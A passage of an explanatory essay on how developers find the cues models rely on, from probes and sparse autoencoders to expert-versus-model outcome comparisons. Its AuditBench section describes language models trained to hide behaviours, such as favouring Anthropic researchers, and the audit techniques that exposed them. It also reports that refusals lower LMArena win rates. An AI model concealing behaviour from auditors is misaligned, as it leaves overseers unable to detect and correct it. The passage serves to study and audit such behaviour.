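| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Maps made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model, but only people given both a warning and concept scores tended to reject it. Concept scores require someone to name the concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown proxies. Because of the false alarms, a highlighted ruler should still be treated as a hypothesis and tested by erasing the ruler to see whether the label changes.

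### Searching inside the model

Newer methods look for concepts in a model's internal activity. The simplest is a *linear probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's answers depend on it.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a model can represent a distinction internally without using it correctly in its answers. Six open-weight language models, in their original and assistant versions, judged whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Likewise, even if a probe finds the border inside the mole model, the model may still rely on the ruler.

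Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages. A probe trained only on news texts, using the model's activity from before this training, also gave inverted answers on the chats. A developer might therefore get an early warning by training a probe on the planned examples and testing it on other kinds of text before training the model on them.

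An investigator can use a *sparse autoencoder* without first naming a property to look for. It rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and people or language models then try to describe each feature. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much such tools help in *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to admit. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. An AI investigator investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

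| Tools available to the investigator | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answers had to start with | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They raised the number of successful investigations of one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, from one to eight out of 16, but several other tools did better on the same model. Making the model write the user's messages exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 29 of 32 investigations, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which supplied the cue to test.

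Some audits failed because models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. The success rates don't penalise such false alarms, because one correct guess in ten counts as a success. Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents describing it, which suggests that wrong cues may be harder to detect when an agent is taught by demonstration.

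People may do better than the investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a planted objective. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than cues a model learned by accident, because the training that plants them leaves a narrow, recognisable trace.

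Developers can also search the teaching data before training on it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to seven datasets of human choices between two answers. The autoencoders reduced the difference between the answers' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, to 32 features, about four of which applied to a typical pair. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how that feature affected people's choices with answer length held constant.

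On LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and bold type raised it by 19. Relabeling harmful examples improved a later safety score by 37% without reducing general performance. On average, predictions based on features like these achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

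In one dataset, people had also explained their choices. At least one of the features in a pair matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features that didn't apply to the pair. The match is well above chance, but the 33.3% for irrelevant features suggests that the standard for a match was lenient. The explanations may also be wrong, as the ball-catchers' were. Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gets closer to causes by editing answers and recording how a reward model's preferences change. It trains a system to explain those preferences, then uses the explanations to find biases and build data that corrects them.

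### When nobody can name the expert's cue

All these tests help the developer find out which cue the model uses. But if the dermatologist relies on a tacit cue, the developer doesn't know which cue the model should use instead, so they can't measure it or build conflict cases around it.

Comparing moles that are indistinguishable in the model's data can show whether a dermatologist knows something that the model doesn't. If the moles the dermatologist calls suspicious turn out to be cancerous more often than the others, the dermatologist has extra information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) turns this into a formal statistical test. The test gave strong evidence that emergency doctors used valuable information missing from a standard risk score when deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut.

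The model can then supply the candidate cues, and the expert only has to judge cases. Combining the methods above gives a procedure like this:

1. The developers collect candidate cues from the model, using attribution maps, internal features or small edits that change its answer. They don't need to name a cue if they can show examples of it.
2. They run the model on many cases that the dermatologist has judged, and pick out those where the two disagree. They add some cases where the two agree, in case both rely on the same proxy.
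3. The dermatologist judges the selected cases again under normal working conditions, without seeing the model's answer.
4. The developers wait for an outcome that depends on neither opinion, such as a biopsy read by someone who knows neither answer.
5. They check which candidate cues separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong, and edit those cues in new cases to confirm their effect.

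*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a program that changes a photograph of the retina just enough to reverse a classifier's diagnosis. It can add signs of disease to a healthy eye while keeping the pattern of blood vessels, and specialists found the results realistic. If a similar program got a classifier to label a mole suspicious by drawing a ruler beside it, the edit would reveal that the classifier was using rulers as a cue, even if nobody had suspected it.

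The procedure needs many cases. If the dermatologist and the model disagree on 2% of photographs, the developers need about 5,000 photographs to find 100 disagreements. Biopsies alone would rarely reveal cancers the dermatologist missed, because doctors seldom remove moles that look harmless to them. The developers would therefore have to follow the moles that were not removed for long enough to see whether any became dangerous.

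Working conditions matter because an artificial test can remove the cue the developers are looking for. Suppose 20 of 100 moles have smooth borders but have grown since the spring. In the clinic, the dermatologist calls those 20 suspicious, while a model that judges borders from close-ups calls them harmless, so they agree on only the other 80. If the test shows the dermatologist only the close-ups, she can't see the growth either, and they may agree on all 100 even though the model still misses growth.

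Real tests remove cues in the same way. Chick sexers scored lower on pictures than they do with live birds. Most of the research reviewed in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* found that radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they could see a woman's earlier scans, so a test without those scans would underrate radiologists. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), two models predicted jurors' leanings from questionnaires better than professional jury consultants did. This fairly compares how well each used the questionnaires, but in a courtroom, consultants can also watch jurors answer questions.

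The setting may matter less than the information available. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of mammogram test sets and found no significant difference in performance between radiologists at a workshop and those at their own clinics. Both groups saw the same test images, so the study doesn't show that either performed as they would with real patients.

To find out what the dermatologist misses when working only from a close-up photograph, the developers can ask for two judgements of each mole, one from the photograph and one with the patient present. If the second is right more often, the dermatologist is using information that isn't in the photograph, and the model can't learn it from more labelled close-ups.

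### Deciding who was right

Once the outcomes are known, the developers can sort the moles by both answers and calculate how many in each group were cancerous. The figures here are fictitious:

| | Model says "harmless" | Model says "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist says "harmless" | 2% | 15% |
| Dermatologist says "suspicious" | 15% | 40% |

In this table, the model and the dermatologist rely on different cues, and both cues are valid. Cancer is more likely when either one flags it, regardless of the other's answer, so a clinic would do best to use both answers. The developers shouldn't retrain the model to copy the dermatologist, because that could erase a useful cue.

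If just 2% of the moles that only the model flagged were cancerous, its flags would add nothing to the dermatologist's opinion. The model would be wrong in these cases, and the developers should look for the proxy that led to the flags. If the 2% applied instead to the moles that only the dermatologist flagged, the dermatologist would be wrong, and training the model to copy the dermatologist more closely would make it worse.

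A proxy can still look like a valid cue in the table. If another doctor had put rulers beside some worrying moles, a model that relied on the rulers could appear to have found cancers that the dermatologist missed. The developers should repeat the comparison with photographs from a clinic that uses rulers differently, where the rulers should no longer predict cancer.

Outcomes also can't show whether a teacher ought to use a cue. In the loan decisions that Weller and Barkett studied, the bank's past policy gave an applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as length of employment, and gave foreign-worker status only slightly less. The language models relied on both less than the bank did. When the researchers told the models the bank's weights, the models moved only slightly towards its policy, partly because they still didn't use these characteristics as the bank did. Even if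 sex or nationality predicts repayment, the law may forbid a bank to use it. A developer would therefore have to decide whether the bank's policy is acceptable before treating the mismatch as the model's mistake.
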